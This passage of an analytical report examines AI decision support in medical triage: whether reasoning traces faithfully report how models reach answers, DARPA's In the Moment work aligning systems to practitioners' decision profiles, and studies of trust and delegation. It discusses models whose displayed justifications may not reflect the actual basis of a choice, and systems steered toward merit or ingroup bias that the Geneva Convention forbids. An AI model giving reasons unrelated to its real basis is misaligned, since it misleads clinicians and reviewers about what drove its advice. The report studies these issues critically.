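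General tests also don't show how a model behaves on clinical questions, but a hospital can run its own tests. In the palpitations case, a tester could delete the asthma from the woman's history and ask again. If the model then recommends adenosine, her asthma affected the choice. If it still recommends verapamil, something else was enough to produce that answer, and the paragraph about asthma may have played no part in it. The tester should examine the text the clinician will see, because a summary can omit a hint that the full trace disclosed.

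How much faithfulness matters depends on the decision. A physician choosing between adenosine and verapamil can ask whether the patient has asthma and whether adenosine is dangerous for asthmatics. Both answers are useful even if the model reached its recommendation another way. But in the helicopter decision, the medic has to judge the priorities behind the recommendation. If the trace cites one casualty's better chance of survival when the model actually favoured that casualty for being younger, examining the casualties would not reveal the discrepancy. A tester could detect it by swapping their ages and changing nothing else.

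### The argument against showing reasons to users

Lack and colleagues want developers and trainers to actively discourage people from asking models to justify their answers. Their argument has five main steps.

1. A trace has the form of human thought. Phrases such as "on reconsidering the evidence" invite readers to see the system as something that thinks.
2. This alone doesn't make anyone defer to it, since people think too and nobody would ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and many now believe that of AI.
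3. A trace can't justify that belief, because it may not report how the model arrived at its answer. It can also lead readers to assume too much. Someone impressed by a model's work on pneumonia may trust it with a rarer disease that it handles badly.
4. Explanations in medicine have made clinicians give more weight to AI advice without necessarily making them better at telling right advice from wrong.
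5. Clinicians don't need the reasons anyway. Here Lack and colleagues adopt London's argument that good trials can justify an AI system, as they do a drug.

In a paediatric care study cited as an example of unearned authority, some explanations contradicted known medical facts. Such contradictions are a clear warning that the model may be wrong, but some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

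Lack and colleagues accept that reasoning traces can make models more accurate and easier to monitor. They don't claim that traces necessarily increase deference, and they cite Xu and colleagues' finding that physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. They would reconsider their position if someone showed that a trace was faithful and useful and that it helped people reject wrong answers. Perfect faithfulness alone wouldn't be enough for them, because a trace can accurately report how a model reached a wrong answer without leading the reader to reject it.

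The inference from medical experiments is the weakest part of the argument. Most of that evidence comes from heat maps and lists of features, which give a reader much less to examine than sentences do. Lack and colleagues base their claim that explanations make people more likely to follow wrong advice on the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which was inconclusive on that point. A trial also cannot establish whether a particular recommendation suits the patient a medic is treating.

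The best reply is that a reader can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. A physician about to give adenosine would benefit from seeing the words "poorly controlled asthma" even if they played no part in the model's calculations, and she would lose that reminder if the screen showed only the name of a drug. The ChatGPT Health answers that named a dangerous symptom before giving false reassurance support this point. The physicians who used CORA kept their right answers in 23 of 25 cases when they read the sources and found no support for the wrong answer, so the cited text either helped them or at least did no harm.

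This reply justifies showing specific claims about the patient and the exact passage behind the advice to someone with the knowledge to judge them and the time to look. Most products display much more. The reply doesn't justify a page of fluent reasoning, because the physicians in Yan and colleagues' study could prefer such reasoning even when the answer was wrong. It also doesn't justify showing a paragraph of plausible criteria to a reader who can't tell when they apply. For the man under the slab, the screen could show "trapped four hours (bystander)" and the sentence in the crush-injury protocol about fluids before release. The hospital could store the full trace for whoever reviews the case later.

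An experiment could settle the disagreement by giving clinicians the same right and wrong advice with a trace, with a few checkable claims, or with nothing. None of the studies described here did this. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar design for citations, pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely share their subject, and with no sources. If clinicians rejected more of the wrong advice when they could see the trace, the main objection to showing it would no longer hold. If they rejected less, developers would have good reason to reserve traces for testing and monitoring.

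## Building a decision profile from a trusted practitioner

Guidelines can cover known risks, such as giving adenosine to a patient with asthma, but they can't settle which of two salvageable casualties should get the only helicopter seat. For choices like that, a designer can pick a practitioner whom colleagues trust, measure how that person tends to decide, and build a system that decides the same way. Much of the research on this approach comes from In the Moment, DARPA's programme on algorithmic decision-makers.

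### The In the Moment programme

DARPA's In the Moment programme assumes that some triage decisions have no agreed answer. Its manager, Matt Turek, counts a decision as difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, no correct answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values all play a part (*Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*, 2023).

An error rate means little for difficult decisions, so *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) proposes an alignment score based on attributes such as risk tolerance and rule-following. Turek uses "trust" to mean willingness to delegate these decisions to the system, not a general attitude towards it.

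DARPA divided the work among several teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology develop ways to measure how people decide. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the systems. Kitware's contract is worth $11.5 million, according to its *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High*. CACI runs the evaluation, while a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on policy, law and ethics. Separating evaluation from development is sensible because a developer who also wrote the test could tune the system to pass it.

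DARPA originally planned to start with small units in remote places and then move on to mass-casualty events. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a second phase, begun in April 2025, that extends the work to cyber defence, where a system has to balance keeping data confidential, intact and available. It also aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation, whereas DARPA had earlier expected the research to support both fully automated systems and ones that a person could override. The goal for delegation has risen from a 60% preference for aligned systems over unaligned ones to 85%. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that Britain is testing the same idea.

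### Choosing attributes and writing scenarios

Researchers first need a list of decision-making attributes. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) took six from earlier psychological research and from interviews with triage experts about how they reach decisions. They then published 62 scenarios that test these attributes. The evaluation team later used four other attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

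| Attribute | What someone with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| **2024 dataset** | |
| Protocol focus (3 scenarios) | Follow the rules even when an exception seems sensible |
| Fairness (6) | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion (8) | Prefer a narrower range of outcomes, even if the expected result is somewhat worse |
| Continuing care (12) | Stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones |
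| Moral desert (12) | Favour patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others |
| Utilitarianism (21) | Try to save the most people, even if this means rationing care |
| **Later set** | |
| Merit focus | Prioritise patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Prioritise patients according to how closely they are connected to the medic's own unit |
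| Personal safety | Put their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the current ones |

Other teams in the programme tried different lists. Soar Technology's researchers began with willingness to deny care, quality of life and mission success, then tried at least two more sets. Since they changed the list so often, it probably hasn't captured how experts differ.

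Cognitive scientists wrote the 62 scenarios so that each choice would show a high or low level of an attribute. The scientist who wrote a scenario assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The team wanted the labels to be obvious, but motives are harder to separate in real decisions.

In one scenario, a rural ambulance crew is loading a wounded man when they learn he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance can take only one patient. Leaving with the robber counts as high continuing care, and swapping him for the clerk counts as low. But a paramedic might care a lot about continuity and still make the swap because she thinks the clerk deserves the place more. Her continuing-care score would then fall because of her view on moral desert. Hu and colleagues label some choices with several attributes, but their scenarios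 test one attribute at a time.

Another scenario has six casualties, a medic and an inexperienced assistant. If the two work together, all six patients have a moderate chance of survival. If they split up, the medic's three patients have a high chance and the assistant's three a low one. Hu and colleagues label splitting up as the risk-averse choice. This makes sense for a medic who thinks about the total number of survivors, because that number varies less if they split up. For example, if each patient's chance is 50% when the two work together, and 80% or 20% when they split up, both plans save three people on average, but splitting up has a variance of 0.96 compared with 1.5. However, a medic who wants to avoid leaving any patient with a low chance would work together with the assistant and be scored as a risk-taker.

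### Scoring a practitioner's answers

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Soar Technology measured individuals' decision attributes. Participants took psychometric tests of traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules, then made triage decisions on a computer. In one scenario, they saw two casualties and chose among five courses of action. Their choice showed how strongly they prioritized saving the most lives over treating the most critical patient.

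In a first study, ten people, some without medical training, each gave up to 28 answers across three scenarios. Their answers fell into clusters, which Cohn and colleagues took as a sign that people have distinct styles. Ten people are too few to show that the same clusters would appear in another group.

People who make decisions differently can have the same average score. Suppose one medic always splits her supplies evenly between her own unit and strangers, and scores 0.5 for affiliation each time. Another medic helps her own unit first in half the scenarios and strangers first in the other half, depending on their wounds. Both average 0.5, but a system that always picked the even split would rarely match the second medic's choices.

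Cohn and colleagues therefore use the whole spread of a person's answers. They place a small smooth curve over each answer and add the curves together, which gives a distribution P. The system's answers give a distribution Q. They compare the two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all possible scores. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In an internal test with single-number targets, most alignment scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions the researchers had written to match the target perfectly. Using distributions as targets separated good matches from bad ones more clearly.

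But estimating a distribution takes many answers, and a smooth curve makes a handful look more informative than they are. Preliminary analyses suggested 30 to 50 answers per person for each scenario, but the researchers used about 12 per attribute in one study and scenarios with only six in the next.

To get more information from a few answers, Cohn and colleagues later asked a larger group to complete both simple trade-offs and realistic scenarios. They used the responses to estimate how likely people at each level of an attribute were to make each choice, which let them estimate a new person's probable level from that person's choices. When they reanalysed an earlier study, profiles scored this way predicted trust and delegation better than the original scores did. However, they developed the method after the original scores gave weak results for one attribute, so it needs testing on new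 participants.

Someone also has to decide whose profile to use. DARPA's original description refers to trusted humans, who might include an admired surgeon. But the programme's trust experiments compare the system with the medic who would be delegating to it. Using the surgeon's profile can produce a different system from using the medic's, since the medic may trust the surgeon because the surgeon makes better choices than she would.

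### From a profile to a choice

Hu and colleagues steered language models with written instructions. For high fairness, they told the model to treat everyone alike. For low fairness, they told it to favour people it saw as more significant or useful, and added, "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices".

The software also used a form of voting to offset the model's default bias. It asked the model five times with instructions for the target and five times with the opposite instructions, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the target is high fairness and the model usually picks patient Y. With high-fairness instructions it picks X twice and Y three times, and with low-fairness instructions it picks Y all five times. X ends with two votes and Y with minus two, so the software chooses X, which the high-fairness instructions made more likely.

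Written instructions work less well for a profile such as "merit 0.2, affiliation 0.8". Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the language model rate the options instead, and leave the choice to arithmetic:

1. The software finds five labelled scenarios with similar wording to the new one, chosen so that together they cover every possible score for the attribute.
2. The model receives these examples, a definition of the attribute, the new scenario and all the options.
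3. For each option, it writes a reasoning statement, then a score for how strongly the option expresses the attribute.
4. The software repeats this for every attribute in the profile. It can also run the model five times and average the scores.
5. The software picks the option whose scores are nearest to the target.

"Nearest" means the smallest Euclidean distance. If an option's ratings are r₁, r₂ and so on, and the target values are t₁, t₂ and so on, then:

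distance = √[(r₁ − t₁)² + (r₂ − t₂)² + …]

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues) uses this method for battlefield scenarios, with ratings from 0 to 100.

In an invented example, a truck has overturned and two soldiers are badly hurt. The driver belongs to an allied army and caused the crash by speeding. The passenger belongs to the same unit as the practitioner whose profile the system copies. The practitioner scores 0.2 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation, so she mostly ignores blame but strongly favours her own unit. The model rates option A, treating the driver first, at 0.1 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, and option B, treating the passenger first, at 0.6 and 0.9.

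- Option A: √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51
- Option B: √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.41

Option B is nearer, so the system treats the passenger first. If the researchers had measured the practitioner's affiliation focus as 0.5, option A would have been 0.22 away and option B 0.57 away, and the system would have treated the driver first. The patients, the model and its ratings are the same in both cases.

The choice switches when her affiliation score drops below 0.725, so an error of less than 0.1 is enough. Suppose she truly favours her own unit in 80% of comparable scenarios, and her score is the share of test scenarios in which she does so. If researchers give her only six scenarios, she has about a 34% chance of favouring her unit in four or fewer, which would put her score at 0.67 or lower. With 40 scenarios, the chance of a score below 0.725 is about 9%. A short questionnaire could therefore change who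 gets treated first even if the practitioner answers honestly and the system works perfectly.

The model's ratings matter just as much. If it had rated option B's merit at 0.75 instead of 0.6, option A would have won. The formula also weights merit and affiliation equally. If a gap in merit counted more than 1.6 times as much as a gap in affiliation (before taking the square root), option A would also win. A profile of two scores doesn't record how much each attribute matters to the practitioner when the two conflict. Adams and colleagues leave such weights to future work. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision, which may help with part of the problem.

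Unlike written instructions, this method lets the software store the ratings and apply another practitioner's profile without running the model again, because the ratings don't depend on the target profile. Before adopting a profile, a hospital could use the stored ratings to check how many decisions would change if each score were slightly higher or lower.

### How accurately systems match their targets

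Hu and colleagues measured alignment accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the system picked the option whose label matched its target. Their best results came from a version of Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

| How the system chose | Accuracy with a high target | Accuracy with a low target |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Written instructions | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Instructions and weighted voting | 83.0% | 86.4% |

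A system that ignores the target should score near 50%. If it answers a two-option question the same way both times, it will match the high label or the low label but not both. Five votes for the target alone did no better than a single answer, so the gain from voting came from subtracting the votes for the opposite target.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same dataset, using written instructions without voting. Four general-purpose models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%, and the largest did not score highest. Kaleido-XXL, which other researchers had trained to judge how human values apply to a situation, averaged 82.6% but got only 50% on fairness. Scores on individual attributes rest on very few scenarios. Protocol focus, for example, has three scenarios, each tested with a high and a low target, so a score of 83.3% means five right answers out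 of six.

Matching several attributes together is harder. Adams and colleagues tested their rating method on two datasets unrelated to triage, one about moral questions and one about the quality of chatbot answers. Targets ranged from one attribute to all five or six. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method picked the nearest option 58.9% of the time on the first dataset and 68.4% on the second, more often than written instructions did (54.8% and 57.2%). Random choice would be right about half the time, so the method's result on the first dataset is a small improvement on guessing.

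Adams and colleagues report that the rating method improved the average alignment score in battlefield triage by 31% over an unaligned system, with gains on most targets. Their score compares the target with the average attribute value of all the system's choices, so errors can cancel out. A system with a target of 50 would score perfectly if half its choices had a value of 0 and half had a value of 100. McVay and colleagues report that aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than unaligned ones on all four later attributes and on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants. They don't give the accuracy for individual decisions, which a buyer would need to know.

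### Systems that reason from past cases

Parallax Advanced Research worked with Drexel University and Knexus Research on a system that compares each new decision with earlier ones. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues) outlines the design. Several programs analyse each possible action. One simulates what might happen next, another estimates facts nobody has observed, and a third applies the quick rules of thumb people use under pressure. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* (Molineaux, Weber and colleagues) applies the approach to triage, using datasets and scoring tools from Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology.

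For the overturned truck, the system would look up past cases similar to treating the passenger first. Suppose the three closest have affiliation scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the system weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity. Its estimate for the passenger is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.77. It does the same for the driver and picks the option whose estimate is closer to the target. The last step resembles Kitware's, but the scores come from labelled cases that a reviewer can look up.

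*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with the instructions and voting that Hu and colleagues had used. The systems chose insurance plans for three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Across 1,000 questions for each person, the case-based system and GPT-4 both matched the expected choice 89.2% of the time, and GPT-5 matched it 89.5% of the time. The language models were nearly perfect for the people with tolerances of 0 and 1 but worse than the case-based system for the person with a tolerance of 0.5.

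Mainali and colleagues suggest that it is hard to describe a moderate attitude to risk without using words that describe the extremes. The voting may also have contributed, because for the moderate person the software subtracted the votes for both extremes. This would penalise the right plan whenever a very cautious or very bold person would also have picked it. The rating method avoids both problems because it can aim directly at 0.5, but Mainali and colleagues didn't test it.

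Their comparison provides little evidence about how well these systems copy real people, because a neural network had estimated the risk tolerance for each plan and the "right" choices therefore came partly from another model. The case-based system also learned from 5,000 labelled examples, while the language models received none. An organisation with few labelled triage decisions might find the language models easier to set up, while one with a good archive could prefer the case-based system because its clinicians can inspect the cases.

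### Matching one clinician's choices

Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, used his own decisions, rather than a set of attributes, as the target. For *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024), he decided which patient in each of 200 invented pairs should get an appointment first. Three models, all since replaced, chose between the same pairs before and after seeing 100 of his other decisions as examples.

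He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Kappa before examples | Kappa after examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If each model picked the first and second patient about equally often, as he did, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreement on roughly 58% of pairs. The examples appeared to help one model and make the other two worse, although results varied considerably between runs. Without the examples, all three models agreed with him more often on pairs he considered easy.

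Kohane combines the change in agreement with the change in consistency in an Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

C is the model's average agreement with the clinician, P is its average agreement with itself over repeated runs, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Kohane sets λ to 1, so if agreement with the clinician rises from 0.17 to 0.26 and consistency from 0.50 to 0.60, the ACI is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19.

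The ACI is useful because an unaligned model may already agree with a clinician, and a vendor shouldn't get credit for that agreement. But the ACI can be positive even when alignment fails. If agreement with the clinician fell by 0.05 while consistency rose by 0.30, the ACI would be 0.25, even though the system had become more consistent in making choices the clinician would reject. A buyer should ask for both changes separately, along with the final level of agreement.

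Kohane's low figures and Hu and colleagues' high ones are not directly comparable because they come from different models, methods and kinds of triage. One likely reason for the gap is that Hu and colleagues used options with deliberately obvious labels, while Kohane's choices depended on age, illness, medication and whatever else he considered. A system may follow a label such as "high fairness" very well and still fail to reproduce a particular clinician's choices. Those preferences can also change, and Kohane found that a small change to his own, giving priority to anyone with eye pain, led to large shifts in the models' relative rankings.

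### Whether a profile predicts behaviour

A medic may choose differently at a keyboard than when treating real casualties. McVay and colleagues investigated this by comparing people's attribute scores with their behaviour in open-world virtual reality, where participants could move and act more freely than in a multiple-choice scenario. They report that the scores predicted the order in which people treated casualties, their evacuation decisions and their triage tags. They also list effects involving proximity and the introduction of a threat.

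These results are encouraging because they cover several kinds of behaviour. However, McVay and colleagues list the effects but not their sizes, and a profile can predict behaviour in general without being accurate enough to copy. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between affiliation scores and treatment order could be statistically convincing in a large enough group but explain only 9% of the variation between people. Virtual casualties also can't die, and the fear of being killed may affect personal safety choices more than any others.

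Cohn and colleagues argue that an attribute can stay the same while behaviour changes. In their example, a medic who wants to save the most lives treats the most survivable patients first, then turns to the most critical once enough others are safe. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any inconsistency could be explained as a response to the situation. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict when a given medic will switch, then check whether she does.

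### Copying preferences that medical ethics forbids

The main objection to the approach is that an accurate profile will also copy preferences a medic has no right to act on. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, including the enemy's. It prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar criteria, and allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

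Merit focus conflicts with this rule whenever it changes who goes first. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a patient who set off a bomb is bleeding massively from an abdominal wound, and one of his victims is bleeding moderately from an arm. The unaligned system prioritises the bomber because his wound is more urgent. With a target that emphasises moral judgement, the system prioritises the victim because the bomber intentionally harmed others. If the bomber is a soldier, Article 12 excludes this kind of reason. Other rules might apply to a civilian bomber, but the ordinary medical principle of treating according to need would lead to the same objection.

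Affiliation focus has the same problem. In another of their examples, a medic must choose whether to first treat a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries or an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. The unaligned system follows the rules and treats the enemy first. With a target of 90 for "ingroup bias", the model rates treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, so the system picks the soldier. A medic could lawfully make the same choice if the internal injuries were more urgent, but the system makes it because the soldier belongs to the medic's unit.

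The distance formula does not prevent this because it contains no measure of medical urgency. Two options can be equally near the target even if one patient will die in minutes and the other can wait for hours. The attributes "personal safety" and "search or stay" are easier to defend because they concern the medic's own risk and how she divides her time, and they do not rank patients by who they are or what they did.

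Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation can amplify bias. For instance, a profile based on a practitioner who puts great weight on quality of life could give low priority to patients with severe disabilities. They argue that profiles should complement official doctrine without overriding it. Hu and colleagues say they kept a record of design decisions for ethical review, and they acknowledge that malicious users could align a model to harmful ends. DARPA assigned a team to legal and ethical questions from the start of the programme.

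There is a reasonable case for measuring forbidden preferences, such as favouring one's own side. Medics may have these preferences whether or not anyone measures them, and a system that can express high affiliation focus can also have it set to zero. An army could use the scores to identify medics who favour their own side, or to check that a system doesn't. Researchers also need both high and low targets to test whether alignment works.

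This is a reason to study merit and affiliation focus, but not to give a working system a high target for either. The software needs to apply Cohn and colleagues' principle. A designer could set both attributes to zero for every user and, before applying the profile, remove any option that delays the more urgent patient without a medical reason. The profile would then affect only choices that the law leaves open. The helicopter decision may still be one of these, because the two priorities that experts disagree about there are both medical.

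### What a justification explains when a target decides

In the rating method, the model writes a reasoning statement for each score, and the final choice follows from the scores and the target. For the passenger in the truck, the statement might be that he belongs to the practitioner's unit and didn't cause the crash. This explains why option B scored 0.9 for affiliation, but not why the system should take affiliation into account at all, which depends entirely on the 0.8 in the profile.

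The system's justification changes with its target. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and the person who tried to stop him. The unaligned system treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. With a high target for moral desert, the system treats the other person first, citing greater "moral merit". In the ambulance scenario, a model aligned to continuing care wrote that it would be inappropriate to judge a patient's worthiness by his actions. A medic who read only that sentence might conclude that the system is committed to impartial care, when someone had just chosen a different target.

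A justification can also make a choice sound better supported than it is. In the scenario with six casualties, the aligned model's justification for splitting up was that it would let the medic focus on the most critical patients, but nothing in the scenario indicated that the medic's three patients were the most critical. Hu and colleagues' voting method picks one reasoning trace at random from those that reached the winning answer, so the displayed reasons can't show how close the vote was.

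The arithmetic is easier to explain faithfully than most language-model output because a designer can show the actual numbers. Rauch and colleagues plan a similar display for the case-based system, showing the factors for and against each action and their weights. Such a display is only as reliable as the ratings behind it, and when a language model gives a rating, its stated reasons may not be what produced it.

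For the truck, the screen could show "Passenger first. This follows Captain Reyes's preference for her own unit (0.8). Below 0.73, the driver would go first." A medic could see at once whose preference decided the order and how easily the result could change. She might also notice that the preference was unlawful, which a fluent paragraph about the passenger's injuries would hide.

If she has delegated the decision, though, she won't be reading the screen when the system makes it. The explanation is then needed by the commander who approves the profile beforehand and whoever investigates afterwards. Cohn and colleagues hope that clear justifications will reduce second-guessing of medics. But investigators should be able to second-guess a decision that came from a forbidden preference, so the system should store the target, the ratings and the distances along with the text. The commander needs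 a list of test cases in which the profile changes who goes first, compared with a system that considers only medical need.

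## Whether medics trust a system that decides as they do

DARPA's case for copying a practitioner's profile depends on the prediction that a medic will trust a system more, and delegate to it more readily, if it decides as she would. Researchers have tested this with military medics, university students and civilians recruited online. Agreement was associated with higher trust or more delegation, but the effect on medics' trust was small, and a medic can agree with a system that is making the same mistake she is.

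### The evaluation with military medical staff

The most relevant evidence comes from In the Moment's own evaluation team. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64 of them. Of the 75, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, physician assistants or emergency medical technicians. Since only 11 people are missing from the results, at least 41 of the 64 were combat medics.

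Participants first answered triage scenarios that measured their decision-making attributes, such as whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. The researchers then chose one target close to each participant's profile and one far from it. Each participant saw decisions by an aligned system that followed the close target, a misaligned system that followed the distant one, and a baseline system with no target, then rated their trust in each system. For a medic who nearly always stays with the casualty in front of her, the aligned system would usually stay too, the misaligned system would usually go and look for others, and the baseline would do what its language model tends to do without instructions.

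Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, as measured by an alignment score. The correlation between this score and trust was 0.22 when the systems used a single attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 when they used several (256 ratings from 64 people). Neither result is likely to be due to chance.

Still, a correlation of 0.22 is weak. Its square is 0.048, so differences in alignment account for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. If both scores followed a bell curve, the more closely aligned system would have the higher trust rating in about 57% of randomly chosen pairs of ratings, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference.

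The 5% may understate how much alignment matters to any one medic, because some people rate every system generously and others harshly, and alignment can't explain that variation. But the design favoured a strong result, because the researchers chose targets close to and far from each person's profile. Two products on the market would probably differ less in how well they match a given medic, so her trust in them would differ less too.

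### What the delegation figures mean

McVay and colleagues also asked participants which system they would delegate to. The better the alignment, the more likely they were to choose the aligned system over the baseline, with an odds ratio of 2.75. For a medic who was equally likely to choose either system, that ratio would raise the chance of choosing the aligned one from 50% to 73%.

That is the effect of raising the alignment score by one unit, and McVay and colleagues don't state how large a unit is. If the score runs from 0 to 1, one unit is the difference between no match and a perfect match, and an improvement of 0.2 would raise the medic's chance of choosing the aligned system from 50% to only about 55%.

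"Delegators" chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85% of forced choices, the figure most likely to appear in a sales presentation. McVay and colleagues don't define "delegator" or say how many there were. The word could cover all 64 participants, or only those who had already said they would delegate to at least one of the systems. If all 64 counted and each made four choices, they chose the aligned system about 218 times out of 256. If only 24 counted, they chose it about 82 times out of 96, and the other 40 participants may not have wanted to delegate at all. In that case, the aligned system would have been the chosen delegate in less than a third of all 256 choices.

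A forced choice between two systems also doesn't let medics keep the decision or hand it to a colleague, so a medic who prefers one system may still want neither. DARPA (2022) planned to include a human triage professional as an experimental control, but McVay and colleagues report no comparison with a human. Their results can't show whether medics would choose an aligned system over another medic.

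The evaluation's 85% result doesn't show that the systems have reached the programme's goal for delegation, which is also 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes that goal as a share of human decisions delegated to AI. A medic could choose the aligned system in 85% of forced choices and still delegate none of her real decisions.

McVay and colleagues present these results in slides, which leave little room for methods. Two publications from 2025 address the same question, but the slides cite neither. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, by Summerville, Marti and colleagues, is a four-page conference paper, and two of its authors also worked on the military evaluation. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* is a journal article. Anyone who wants to quote the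 85% should first ask the evaluation team who counted as a delegator and whether either publication covers the same 64 people.

### Trials in which the medic was secretly an AI

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains that researchers measured participants' attributes first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The attributes included merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life a patient could expect. Participants then reviewed the responses of a "lead medic", who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI system. Dstl's announcement in March 2026 gave no results.

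Concealing the AI prevents anyone from rejecting the lead medic out of a general dislike of machines, so any difference between the aligned and misaligned versions should come from their decisions. But an army that deployed such a system would have to tell its medics that it was an AI. If people apply different standards to humans and software, the trials could overstate how readily those medics would delegate to it.

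### Delegating to a person or to software

Lee's (2024) master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, compared human and automated collaborators in an experiment. Lee asked 132 people, mostly from one large university, to imagine being a primary care physician who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had one to five points for the severity of the illness, for the profit from treatment and for the relationship that treatment would build. Participants had to maximize the total while keeping the relationship points at least ten above the profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for each point short of that margin.

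After participants made their selection, the experimenter introduced a fictional collaborator, described as either a person or automation. Participants saw the collaborator's point totals, but not which patients it had selected, and could accept its selection or keep their own. Aligned collaborators had the best selection that met the ten-point rule, while misaligned ones also had a high total but broke the rule.

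Participants accepted the aligned collaborator's selection in 39 of 66 cases and the misaligned collaborator's in none of 66. This looks much stronger than the military result, but the misaligned selection was also worse, because it broke a rule that participants had just learned and carried a penalty. Anyone who wanted a good score had reason to reject it, whether or not they cared about shared goals. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants objected to the collaborator's goals or to the quality of its answer.

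Because the task's point system defined a best answer, Lee's counts can be converted into RAIR and RSR. In the aligned groups, ten people had already found the best selection alone. Of the other 56, 34 switched to it, a RAIR of 61%. In the misaligned groups, eight people had found the best selection alone and all eight kept it, an RSR of 100%, though eight is too few to support a general claim. Participants also had an unusually easy way to check whether the collaborator had broken the rule, by subtracting the profit total from the relationship total.

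The other 22 people in the aligned groups rejected a selection that scored higher than their own. Some may have had a good reason. Across the experiment, 38 participants put severity first, even though the instructions didn't tell them to, and several explained that the sickest patients should always come first in health care. This lowered their scores by an average of about seven points out of a possible 153, and all 38 kept their own selection.

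For these people, the "aligned" collaborator shared the experimenter's goals but not their own. Their refusals may be better evidence that goals matter to delegation than the comparison of 39 with zero, because those in the aligned groups turned down an answer with a better official score. However, Lee asked about priorities only after participants had decided, so some may have come up with a principle to justify their choice.

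Twenty-four people accepted the human collaborator's selection and 15 accepted the automated one's. Lee compared these counts and found no significant difference (p = .15). If each aligned group had 33 members, though, the acceptance rates were 73% and 45%. A test that also counts the refusals gives a p-value between about .02 and .05, depending on the version, so the preference for a human may be real. Some participants told Lee that they had accepted the human's selection to protect the person's feelings, and some had considered the person's chances of promotion. Participants in the British trials, who thought the lead medic was human, could have had similar motives that wouldn't apply to software.

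### Whether explanations add to agreement

In a pilot for the same DARPA programme, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues studied agreement and explanations together (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025). In the study, 263 civilians without medical training each made choices in four triage scenarios, then read four similar ones in which a fictional decision-maker had made either the same kind of choice or the opposite one. For example, a participant who had chosen to treat a child with a good chance of a better life might see the decision-maker choose or pass over another child with a different injury.

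Participants then rated statements about the decision-maker on a five-point scale. Eighty-one people saw an explanation of each choice, 85 could open one by pressing a button, and 97 had no explanation. Trust was higher when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant (odds ratio 1.87, p = .02). It was lower without an explanation (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10), but chance could plausibly account for that difference.

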